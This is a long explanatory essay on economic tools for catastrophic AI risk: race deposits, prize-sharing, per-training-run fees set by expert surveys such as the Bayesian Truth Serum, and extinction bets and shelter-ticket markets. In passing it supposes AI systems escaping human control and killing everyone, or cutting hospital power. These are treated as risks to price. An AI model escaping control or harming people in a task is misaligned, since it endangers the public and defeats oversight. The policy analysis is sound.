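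### When the prize is worth more than the deposit

A developer might decide that winning the race is worth losing its deposit. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, and the leader pays $10 billion to deploy and has a 90% chance of winning. Without a deposit, leading is worth $80 billion more on average than following. If the leader also forfeits a $40 billion deposit, it is still $40 billion better off on average than if it let its rival win.

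Tan's planner, who only compares deploying now with never deploying, would not object because $100 billion is well above the $55.6 billion threshold. If certification would raise the chance of safety from 90% to 99%, the planner should also consider waiting for it. The two rivals together would gain $40 billion on average from deploying now and $85 billion from deploying a certified system later, ignoring the cost of the delay.

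A developer that expects its rival to deploy immediately will wait for the certificate only if it would otherwise forfeit at least $80 billion (πV − I). The deposit therefore has to grow with the prize as well as the harm. For a $1 trillion prize, the deposit would have to be $890 billion. Tan concedes that if the loser of the race would also lose its independence, a developer could rationally forfeit the deposit to gain "total strategic dominance".

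### Sharing the prize with the loser

Because a deposit leaves the prize untouched, Tan would combine it with an agreement to share the winnings. O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed such an agreement in 2020 under the name "windfall clause". The more the follower receives, the less each rival gains by going first. The racing threshold reaches the planner's threshold when the follower's share is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

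In the example, no deposit is needed if the follower receives 40%, and a 20% share could reduce the deposit from $40 billion to $20 billion.

Rivals must share the prize more equally when the system is more dangerous. If a catastrophe would cost each rival $1 trillion, the follower would need 47.6% of the prize. If the follower got exactly half, neither rival would want to go first, even with a perfectly safe system, because each would rather let the other pay the $10 billion. Tan thinks it is sensible to err toward equal sharing, since the world can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is reasonable if the system might cause extinction, but sharing too equally could also keep a safe and useful system off the market indefinitely.

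Monitoring can show a leader that its rival is years behind, so the leader can take time to make its system safer. But it can also show a follower that the leader is about to win, and the follower may then deploy whatever it has. Tan expects a guaranteed share of the prize to make this rushed deployment less tempting.

Experimental evidence gives some support to the worry about followers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, paired players in a race that lasted about nine rounds on average. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. The player who went furthest won 100 units of the experiment's currency. Players who fell behind were drawn to the unsafe option. The experiment does not test whether a shared disaster cancels out, because only a player who won or tied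 for first risked a setback.

A promise to share is hard to enforce because the winner pays only after it has won. Tan's model assumes that the winner may gain overwhelming military, political and economic power, in which case nobody could make it keep its promise. Sharing is easiest to enforce when the winner is not all-powerful, but the race is already less dangerous in that case. Companies could make the promise more credible by owning part of one another before the race ends, although competition authorities might object.

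### Whether small disasters would slow the race

Tan argues that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not by itself slow the race, although many people expect it to frighten developers into slowing down. Tan's examples include an AI trading system that sets off a financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals while balancing the electricity grid, and terrorists who use a freely available model to make a new pathogen. A warning shot may convince both rivals that D is larger than they thought, but this would not slow them because D cancels out.

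A warning shot could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer believes its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance. It thinks going first would cut the chance of a $200 billion loss by ten percentage points, which is worth $20 billion to it. That is more than the $10 billion cost of deploying, so it would want to go first even if the prize were worth nothing. If a warning shot made it think ruin would cost $400 billion, going first would be worth $40 billion to it. Both rivals could reason this way, though at least one would be wrong about whose system is safer.

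But a warning shot might also change their estimate of π, the chance that a system is safe, and this does matter in Tan's model because an unsafe system wins no prize. If both rivals cut their estimate from 90% to 50%, the racing threshold would rise from $11.1 billion to $20 billion. They would stop racing for a $15 billion prize, but not for a $100 billion one.

Tan also accepts that a severe enough warning could lead governments to impose deposits or prize-sharing, which would slow the race. Tan's argument is therefore compatible with the punitive damages Weil proposes for near misses. Those damages would fall on the developer that caused the near miss and not on its rival, so they would not cancel out.

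Developers' public statements in 2026 are some evidence that they do not see the race as unstoppable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. However, a company gives up very little by supporting a slowdown until it has to slow down, and Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work because they leave each company's incentives unchanged.

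### If the rival might wait

D cancels because each developer assumes that if it does not deploy, its rival will. The main difference between Tan's model and other models of the race is whether this assumption holds.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B. A country at the normal pace has a probability x of beating one that accelerates, and if either accelerates, both suffer a cost c from the added danger. If one country keeps to the normal pace, the other has no reason to accelerate as long as

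(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

If coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and x is 25%, both countries can hold back if the shared cost c exceeds 20. A bigger disaster therefore makes restraint easier. But if one country has already accelerated, the other suffers c whatever it does, so the cost cancels out of its decision, as in Tan's model. Both can then end up racing even though they would prefer that neither did.

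*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reaches a similar conclusion about whether to build such a system at all. According to the post, if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make a mutual pause stable, provided each side is sure the other will comply. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race a trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

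Tan answers that Abraham and colleagues' account applies before a race begins, while the suicide region applies once it is under way. Even then, developers may be able to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, and the leader can race to a chosen distance beyond what is known to be safe, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model of this kind by Fudenberg and Koh, in which low risk allows perpetual racing but high risk rules it out, nearly the opposite of Tan's result. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to maintain, so trust again depends on what each firm can see.

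The deposit could be much smaller if developers trusted each other to wait. In the earlier example of a $100 billion prize, with certification raising the chance of safety to 99%, a developer that expects its rival to deploy at once needs $80 billion at stake before it will wait. If it expects its rival to wait too, and each has an even chance of being first with a certified system, $17.5 billion is enough. A deposit that binds both developers could help create this trust, because each would know that the other had money to lose.

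Tan's own formula for safety also weakens the cancellation. In the formula, π rises with research time, but the comparison between leading and following assumes that the rival would deploy at the same moment. If the rival took 30% longer, its chance of a safe system would rise from 90% to 95% under the formula. Following would then halve the risk of ruin, and the racing threshold would double to $22.2 billion. The threshold would also rise if ruin became more costly, so fear of disaster would slow the race.

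The assumption that the winner takes everything matters just as much. Three companies already share most of the market, so coming second has still been worth something. If the follower could expect 30% of the prize without any agreement, the racing threshold would be $27.8 billion, and a $10 billion deposit would raise it to the planner's level. But second place may be worth nothing with the systems Tan has in mind, which could improve themselves and leave competitors behind for good, though nobody knows whether such a lead is possible.

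More rivals make the problem worse. Tan expects D to cancel however many rivals there are, but a planner would have to count each developer's ruin. With five developers instead of two, the deposit in the original example would rise from $40 billion to $100 billion. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that an industry puts more of its resources into speed when the same total is divided among more firms.

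### Deposits between states

The two rivals Tan describes are states, with the United States and China as the main example. A government can require deposits from companies under its control, but no authority can require them from both countries, so the two would have to make deposits voluntarily and agree on who would hold them.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a similar deposit as a way to reassure countries that might otherwise attack the United States to stop it from gaining AI powerful enough to dominate them. The United States could give money or other assets to a third party and forfeit them if it used its AI to threaten another country's survival. Spending money on a gesture of goodwill would not be convincing, since an aggressive government would gladly do the same to buy time. A refundable deposit gives even an aggressive government a reason not to make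 such threats, but only if the deposit is at least as large as what that government would gain from domination.

The deposit could be enormous, and it might become a weaker deterrent as the economy grows. A deposit of $1 trillion is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3%. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit in line with economic growth, or taking it in things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

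Deciding when to return the deposit is also hard. If the custodian returned it on a fixed date, or when AI reached a certain level, the United States could wait until it had the deposit back and then attack. Returning it some years after the United States had developed powerful AI would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate. Another option is never to return it. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise.

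The most serious difficulty is that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The custodian could threaten to destroy the deposit as soon as an attack began, so the attacker would have to strike its victim and the custodian at the same time. This threat could deter an attack, although destroying the deposit would compensate nobody. Patell and Guest consider all of this speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today.

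Tan's deposit has the same weakness if the winner of the race becomes as powerful as the model assumes. If a developer or state thought it had an even chance of recovering its deposit after winning, a $40 billion deposit would deter it no more than a $20 billion deposit it was sure to lose. If it was certain of getting the money back, no deposit would be large enough to deter it.

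## A government fee charged on each training run

Trout's 2024 paper on uninsurable AI risks, revised in July 2025, proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program. A developer would pay the government a fee for every training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover disasters too large for private insurers. The fee would not be refundable, unlike Tan's deposit, which a developer gets back if its system earns a certificate. It would depend on how dangerous experts thought the run was, whereas the old nuclear indemnity fee depended on a reactor's size.

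### Taxing a risk that nobody can insure

If the government survived a disaster, it could use the fees to pay the victims, much as an insurer uses premiums. Nobody could pay claims after extinction, so for that risk the fee is a tax. Economists call it a Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou. Such a tax equals the harm that an activity is expected to do to other people. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage for every tonne of steel it makes, the tax is $50 a tonne. The factory then has a reason to clean up its smoke even if its neighbours never receive the money.

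The fee for a training run is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss it would cause. The firm in the first section would cut its fee from $10 billion to $5 billion by taking its $2 billion precaution. The firm pays the fee before any disaster happens, so it would save this $5 billion whether the disaster would leave the courts open or kill everyone. The fee can also stop a run, since a system expected to earn $7 billion is not worth training if the fee is $10 billion.

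The fee must fall when the developer takes more care. Otherwise the government's cover only protects the $100 billion the firm would have lost in a disaster. Trout later wrote that well-designed government cover would act "akin to a Pigouvian tax", while badly designed cover would create "severe moral hazard". In 2026 Trout and colleagues suggested a looser bargain, in which the government would promise to cover the largest AI losses and might ask for premiums, better security or more transparency in return.

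The fee would do less to slow the last stage of a race. In Tan's model, rivals rush because each would rather deploy first than let the other do so. By then both have paid the fee on their training runs, so, like the shared disaster, it is the same whoever deploys first and doesn't affect their choice. Charging part of the fee at deployment would avoid this problem.

### How far the fee moves with the probability

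Suppose experts think a training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The fee is $100 million. If they think the chance is ten times higher, it is $1 billion. For extinction, with the loss again put at $80,000 trillion, the fees are far larger:

| Chance that the run causes the disaster | Fee for a $1 trillion disaster | Fee for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $80 trillion |
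| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $800 billion |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | $8 billion |

A developer with Anthropic's $131 billion in cash might therefore pay the fee under one estimate of the tiny probability of catastrophe, but give up the run under an estimate ten times higher.

The fee for a real training run would combine the charges for several risks. A run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 million chance of causing extinction would incur a fee of $9 billion, including $8 billion for the extinction risk.

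### Paying experts for answers nobody can check

Trout would set the probability by surveying experts, including employees of the developers that pay the fee, because those employees know the most about their own systems. Forecasters normally earn rewards for being right, but nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a forecaster who gets paid only if the disaster doesn't happen does best by reporting no risk.

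Trout's answer is the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec of MIT published in 2004. Respondents answer a multiple-choice question and also predict what share of the group will choose each answer. They earn more if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. The score of a respondent who chose answer k is

log(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ log(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who chose k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second part sums a term over every possible answer j, where yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of the share who chose j. The sum is zero if the respondent predicts every share exactly and negative otherwise. The number α sets how much predictions count.

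Suppose five experts say whether a training run's risk is higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. Two answer "higher" and predict that 50% of the group will agree. Three answer "lower" and predict that only 20% will answer "higher". The geometric mean of the predictions for "higher" is the fifth root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or about 29%. The actual share is 40%, so "higher" is more common than predicted. For "lower", the predicted share is about 66% and the actual share is 60%. With natural logarithms and α set to 1, the scores are:

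| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Score for the answer | Score for the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 29% | 40% | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.31 |
| Lower | 66% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

If one of the two experts who believed the risk was higher had answered "lower" instead, that expert's score would have dropped from 0.31 to just below zero.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, use the example of people who exaggerate their tax deductions to explain why the method should reward truthful answers. These people tend to think exaggeration is more common than honest taxpayers think it is. They therefore expect the group's average prediction of "yes" answers to be too low, so they expect "yes" to win by being more common than predicted. Honest taxpayers expect the same of "no". Each person's best guess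 at the winning answer is therefore their own truthful answer, even if they know they are in a minority.

### When lying pays better

The proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so that people who agree also make the same predictions. It also assumes that they expect everyone else to be honest, and that the group is large enough that one answer hardly changes the result. Weaver and Prelec doubt that a real survey would meet all of these conditions.

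Few people know much about an unreleased AI model, so there could be too few respondents for the method to work. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case with three respondents in which the method fails to reward honesty. It adds that a score has no lower limit if somebody predicts a share of 0% or 100%, so whoever runs the survey has to restrict extreme predictions. Lehmann describes later versions that work with two or three people.

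The method also needs a fixed list of answers, so experts would have to choose a range of probabilities. In a survey of energy experts that Lehmann reviews, those who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have scored well. Those who chose the range in between would have lost points, a pattern that no single belief about prices explains.

Respondents must also care only about their score, which is unlikely if their employer pays the fee. Suppose the government averages the answers of 100 experts, who all believe that a run has a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If they all answer honestly, the fee is $80 billion. If 20 of them work for the developer and report no risk, the fee falls to $64 billion, so each false answer saves the developer $800 million.

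One remedy is to make the bonuses for honest answers larger than the gain from lying. That might work for a $100 million fee, where each false answer would save the developer $1 million, but it is unlikely to work for an $80 billion fee. The other remedy is to exclude employees' answers when calculating their own employer's fee. The survey would then lose the best-informed answers, and employees could still exaggerate the danger of a rival's system to raise the rival's fee.

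Experts could also agree on their answers beforehand. If all five in the example answered "lower" and predicted that everybody would, each would score zero. Their honest scores also averaged zero, so as a group they would lose nothing by lying. An expert who broke the agreement and answered "higher" could win a large bonus, because nobody would have predicted that answer. But colleagues at one company may trust each other enough to keep the agreement. In an experiment Lehmann describes, people playing a simpler game of this type over many rounds quickly learned to coordinate on false answers. A group paid a flat fee was more honest.

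### What experiments have found

Weaver and Prelec gave 133 people a list of names and terms, a third of them made up, and asked which ones they recognised. Some participants learned that the top third by truth-serum score would each earn $25. They claimed to recognise fewer fake items than people whose bonus depended on chance, even when the experimenters also paid them 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

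Most experiments tell participants that honesty will raise their score but don't explain how. Lehmann argues that they mainly test whether people believe this, and finds that the statement alone makes answers more accurate. In one of these studies, 81% of students said they would vote to donate to a public good if the vote were real, but 40% did when the vote was real. Among students told that the truth serum would reward honesty, 66% said they would vote to donate. Weaver and Prelec provide some evidence that the scoring itself has an effect, since people who saw their scores without any explanation also claimed to recognize fewer fake items as the survey went on.

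Two later studies, which set their methods in advance, are less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, found no significant difference between the answers of people paid by the method and those of people paid a flat fee. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with socially undesirable statements. Neville and Williams expected the truth serum to produce more admissions, but it produced fewer, and paying part of the bonus halfway through to build trust did not help.

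These experiments mostly concerned people's own habits and opinions, with a few dollars at stake. They don't show how experts would estimate a tiny risk when billions of dollars depended on the answer. Lehmann concludes that nobody should use such methods for policy until there is better evidence.

A simpler method, "reciprocal scoring", has done better so far. It pays forecasters for predicting what a separate group of forecasters will say. In a trial with 1,284 people, those who predicted the answers of highly skilled forecasters were almost as accurate as those paid according to real outcomes. But an expert who knows something alarming that the other group doesn't would have little reason to report it, and Trout wants this private knowledge from developers' staff. *Follow the money, not the majority* (Baillon, Tereick and Wang, 2025) proposes a betting-based method for forecasting events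 that never resolve. However, Lehmann reports that a market of this type did not make people more truthful than simply asking them. A government could also use market prices, which the next section discusses.

### Spending the fees on safety research

An insurer has to keep money for future claims, but a government has no reason to save the part of the fee that covers extinction. It can instead spend that money on making extinction less likely. Trout would spend it on safety research and use developers' own contributions to determine which projects receive the most.

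The method is quadratic financing, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018. If contributors give a project the amounts c₁, c₂ and so on, the project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

and the public fund pays the difference between this total and the contributions. If five developers each give $1 million to a project, it receives (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $25 million, of which the fund pays $20 million. If one developer gives $5 million to a different project, that project receives $5 million and the fund pays nothing.

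The formula favours broad support because safety research can benefit companies that didn't pay for it. Suppose each dollar of research is worth 30 cents to each of five developers. The five together gain $1.50, but no developer would spend a dollar to gain 30 cents. Under the formula, when all five contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $5 to the project, which is worth $1.50 to that developer.

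A developer could abuse the formula by splitting a $5 million contribution equally among five subsidiaries that looked independent. Its project would then receive $25 million instead of $5 million. To prevent this, the government would have to treat companies under common control as one contributor. Developers might also favour research that makes their products more useful over research that makes them safer, so somebody would have to decide which projects qualify.

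### The same proposal for dangerous biology

Researchers at Oxford had already proposed charging for catastrophic risk in biology. In 2012 scientists reported that they had made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would help with vaccines and surveillance, while critics feared an accident could start a pandemic. The American government stopped funding some of this research and commissioned a study from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon put numbers on the risk of accidents but could describe the benefits only in words.

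*Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed adding the expected damage from a project to its cost. Suppose a $1 million project has a one-in-a-billion chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the charge is $100,000, and the scientists who award grants would ask whether the project is worth $1.1 million. If the chance were one in 100 million, the charge would be $1 million and the total cost $2 million. Nobody would have to put a number on the benefits, because grant committees already judge whether uncertain research is worth its price.

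A government could make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to estimate the risk correctly. Or a public body could estimate the risk itself and charge laboratories a fee. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) note in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* that only a fee can easily cover the risk of a terrorist using published research, since a court would struggle to decide which laboratory was responsible. Negligence can be hard to prove even in an accident. After foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a British research site in 2007, prosecutors could not show that any particular party had been negligent. The weakness of a fee is that the public body loses nothing if its estimate is wrong, so politicians and laboratories may press it for a convenient one.

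Trout's fee is close to the second version, but it relies on a survey instead of the public body's own analysis. Gryphon Scientific could use records of laboratory accidents and models of how diseases spread, but no comparable records or models exist for an AI system escaping human control. Farquhar and colleagues also propose that the government increase research budgets to offset the charge, so that risky projects become more expensive without reducing the total amount of research. But frontier developers mostly raise their own money, so a large fee would reduce how much they train unless the government gave some of it back.

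Farquhar and colleagues worry that a charge would discourage laboratories from reporting accidents, so they suggest leaving recent accidents out of the calculation of the charge. For AI, this would mean ignoring incidents such as the break-ins of 2026, which are among the best evidence available. A heavy penalty for hiding incidents might protect reporting better.

### Errors that no disaster will correct

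If the fee for extinction is too low, nobody will ever find out, whereas an insurer that charges too little for hurricanes eventually learns this from its claims. The truth serum can't reveal the mistake either, because it scores experts only by comparing their answers with one another's. The five experts in the example would have received the same scores whether the true risk was one in 100 or one in a billion.

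Experts can also share an error. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that a panel of experts mostly forecast much slower AI progress than AI lab leaders, who warn that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is imminent. If the lab leaders are right, most of the panel has made the same mistake, and a fee based on its forecasts would probably be too low.

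The fee would also depend on which experts the government asks. In the 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters estimated the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median specialist said 6%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record on short-term questions, said 1%. A similar disagreement about a training run would change the fee sixfold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that asked specialists, superforecasters and the public about AI-caused catastrophe. A government could at least use it to see how far these groups differ before choosing whom to ask.

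Even with the same experts, the fee can depend more on how the government combines their estimates than on the estimates themselves. Suppose nine experts put a run's chance of causing extinction at 1 in 10 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The fee is $8 billion if the government uses the median and about $8 trillion if it uses the average. Using the average gives weight to the tenth expert's warning, but it also lets one expert stop the run by making the fee too high to pay.

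Short-term questions could provide a partial check. Under a method called choice-matching, experts also predict something that will soon be known, such as how many serious incidents a model will cause next year. Each expert's pay depends partly on how well others who gave the same long-term answer predict the short-term outcome. This works only if experts believe the two answers are related. In a Warsaw study that paired solar panels with reforestation, only 54% of people thought support for one went with support for the other.

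The fee can also be useful without being exactly right. The firm in the first section would take its $2 billion precaution as long as the fee was at least 40% of the correct amount. At 40%, the fee would be $4 billion, and the precaution would save the firm $2 billion by halving it. If the experts set the fee ten times too low, the precaution would save only $0.5 billion and the firm would not take it.

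### Choosing what extinction costs

The size of the loss in the formula depends partly on a moral judgement. If the government also counted 1,000 future lives for each person alive today, the fee at a probability of 1 in 10 million would rise from $8 billion to about $8 trillion. Farquhar and colleagues would have institutions that answer to the public set the value of the loss, and specialists estimate the probability.

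A fee based only on harm can also stop work that would benefit everyone. Cotton-Barratt answers that biology research already receives public funding because of its benefits. But frontier AI developers depend mainly on customers and investors, who may not pay for benefits to other people.

Cotton-Barratt would cap the insurance that a laboratory must buy, perhaps at billions of dollars, and expects the requirement would still make laboratories more careful. A similar cap on Trout's fee would remove most of the charge for extinction risk. If the government counted losses only up to $10 trillion, the fee for a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would be $1 million instead of $8 billion.

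The government could instead fix the total and divide it among developers according to their risk. Suppose five equally risky developers have to pay $10 billion a year between them, or $2 billion each. If one halved its risk, its share would fall to about $1.1 billion. The government would need to know only how the developers' risks compare, and would no longer have to put a value on extinction. But if all five doubled their risk, each would still pay $2 billion.

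### Training abroad

A developer facing an $8 billion fee could train its model in a country that doesn't charge one. Farquhar and colleagues expect few biologists to move abroad to avoid a similar cost, because they want to work at the best laboratories. They also suggest that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers, wherever the research took place. AI developers have more reason to train abroad, since they can rent computers there without relocating their researchers.

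A government could charge its own companies wherever they train, or charge any developer that wants to sell to its residents. The second rule would give foreign companies a reason to pay if the market was large enough. It would not apply to a foreign government that trained a system for its own use, or to a developer that released its model for free.

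## Bets on human extinction

A government that distrusted its panel of experts could try to estimate the probability of catastrophe from a market price. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 30% chance expects to profit by buying below 30 cents or selling above it, so the price tends to settle near the traders' combined estimate.

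### A dollar that nobody can collect

A "yes" contract on human extinction pays only when nobody is left to spend the money, so it is worth nothing to a trader whether they put the chance at 0.1% or 30%.

Traders should bet on survival whatever they believe about the risk of extinction. Suppose "yes" on extinction trades at 5 cents, so "no" costs 95 cents. A trader who sees a 30% chance of extinction and has 95 cents to save for next year does better by buying "no" than by keeping the cash. The trader will have $1 instead of 95 cents if people survive, and the money would be useless if they don't. Everyone would therefore sell "yes" until its price was close to zero.

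Locked-up money distorts prices in the opposite direction. If a contract runs for 24 years and a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid at the end is worth 39 cents today. Even a trader certain of survival would not pay more than that for "no", so the price of "yes" could stay as high as 61 cents before betting against it became worthwhile. An exchange can reduce the problem by investing the stakes. Long Bets, a site for long-range wagers, does this, but half of the growth goes to the foundation that runs the site, according to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*.

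If people survive a disaster, those who bet on it may not be paid, or may be paid in money that has lost value. Suppose a "yes" bet pays $1 if the disaster happens. If the chance of disaster is 10%, the chance that the exchange still pays afterward is 40%, and a dollar then buys half as much, the bet is worth about 2 cents (0.10 × 0.40 × $0.50). It would be worth 10 cents if payment were certain and the dollar kept its value.

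### Paying the pessimist first

In 2012, the economist Garett Jones proposed a way around the collection problem. As *Betting on bad futures* explains, the pessimist receives the money today to spend, and pays back more if the world survives.

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would end the world (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control, though he probably could not collect.

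Let b be the amount the pessimist receives now, R the amount owed later in today's money, T the number of years, r the yearly interest rate after inflation, and p the probability of extinction before the debt falls due. The pessimist breaks even when

b = (1 − p)R / (1 + r)^T

because they repay only if the world survives. Rearranging gives

p = 1 − b(1 + r)^T / R

A pessimist gains from the bet by thinking the risk is higher than this, and an optimist gains by thinking it is lower. The answer depends heavily on the interest rate. The table also covers a second bet, which Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, made with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid $250 and will receive $500, again adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until the same date. That bet lasts slightly less than four years, which the table rounds up to four:

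| Interest rate after inflation | Break-even chance of extinction, 2017 bet | Break-even chance of extinction, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Caplan describes the first bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 invested would double in 13 years. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, and financially it hardly does. Somebody who normally had to borrow at 8% should have accepted Caplan's terms even if they were sure the world would survive.

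Yudkowsky also said that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he hoped to use Caplan's luck for humanity's benefit. The 2026 bet is better evidence of belief, because Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year after inflation. But the publicity may be worth more than the $250 to somebody who wants to warn people about AI.

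### Lending to somebody who expects the world to end

The optimist needs the pessimist to be willing and able to repay. Someone convinced that the world will end has little reason to save for a debt due after that. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower might depend on how strongly he believed in the danger.

If Caplan put the chance of extinction at zero and could earn 2% elsewhere, the 2017 bet would be worthwhile only if he thought repayment was at least 65% likely. A lender who trusted the borrower less would ask for more than $200, and the formula would then give a higher probability of extinction, although nobody had become more worried about AI.

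Jones's post on Econlib (2012) raised the possibility of collateral, which a reader compared with the deposits that futures exchanges require. Collateral suits traders who both expect to need money later, but it takes away the extra money to spend now that the pessimist wanted from the bet. At 2% interest, guaranteeing $200 in 13 years means setting aside $155 today. A pessimist who handed over $155 to receive $100 would have $55 less to spend before the end. They could pledge a house and keep living in it, but they could probably get a cheaper loan from a bank.

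Caplan says that people who expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he has never met one who claimed to do this. *You can't really bet on doom* gives several reasons why they might not borrow. They could be right about the disaster but wrong about the year, and strange financial behaviour could lose them the trust of the people they want to persuade. It adds that even people who know they are dying barely change their spending, except on medical care. Someone who sees a 95% chance of doom also has a reason to plan for the other 5%, in which they will still need a pension. Their failure to borrow is therefore weak evidence that they don't believe their own predictions.

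A belief that the world will end is easier to test when it has a fixed date, but few people who worry about AI could name one. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered members of a religious group that expected the world to end on May 21, 2011 prizes payable before or after that day. The results suggested that the members' belief was sincere, and changing the size of the prizes did not shift it.

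### Tickets to a shelter

Robin Hanson, who proposed the damages formula for "foom", looked for something that people could buy now and would still want as the end approached. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* proposes building shelters that could withstand many kinds of disaster and selling tickets to them years ahead. Each ticket would give its holder a place on a particular date. Traders would pay more for a ticket if they thought a disaster was likely around its date.

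The price would also rise if people became richer or interest rates fell. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* deals with this by pairing each shelter with a nearby resort that is just as spartan but offers little protection. The signal is how many resort tickets it takes to buy one shelter ticket. Hanson thought $2 million could build a shelter for 36 people and stock it for four years.

Suppose a week at the resort costs $500. The chance of a disaster that week is 1 in 100,000, and a place in the shelter would raise a person's chance of survival by 50 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that protection is worth $50, so a shelter ticket costs $550, or 1.1 resort tickets. If the chance of disaster doubled, a shelter ticket would cost $600, or 1.2 resort tickets.

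Hanson would also sell tickets that are valid only if a government adopts a certain policy. If a shelter ticket traded for 1.3 resort tickets with the policy and 1.1 without it, traders would expect three times as much danger with the policy. That would not prove the policy harmful, because a government might adopt it only when things were already going badly.

Fox points out in *Bets on an Extreme Future* that the tickets can reveal the risk only of disasters in which a shelter helps, people have time to reach it and the staff still honour tickets. One of Hanson's readers expected powerful people to confiscate the tickets. Hanson replies that the tickets will have a useful price if they offer a substantial chance of getting in, and that the risk that tickets won't be honoured would distort advice about a policy only if the policy changed that risk.

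This is a reasonable answer for pandemics, including one started with the help of AI. It does not help with an AI system that has escaped human control and can kill everyone above ground, since such a system could probably reach a mine too. If traders expected that, a shelter ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely they thought the disaster was.

### The cost of being right too early

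In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on extreme risks, objects that people who bet on such a disaster make money only if it happens. A trader who greatly overestimates the risk gradually goes broke, while one who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster. Even then, that trader may not lose much if nobody honours the shelter tickets.

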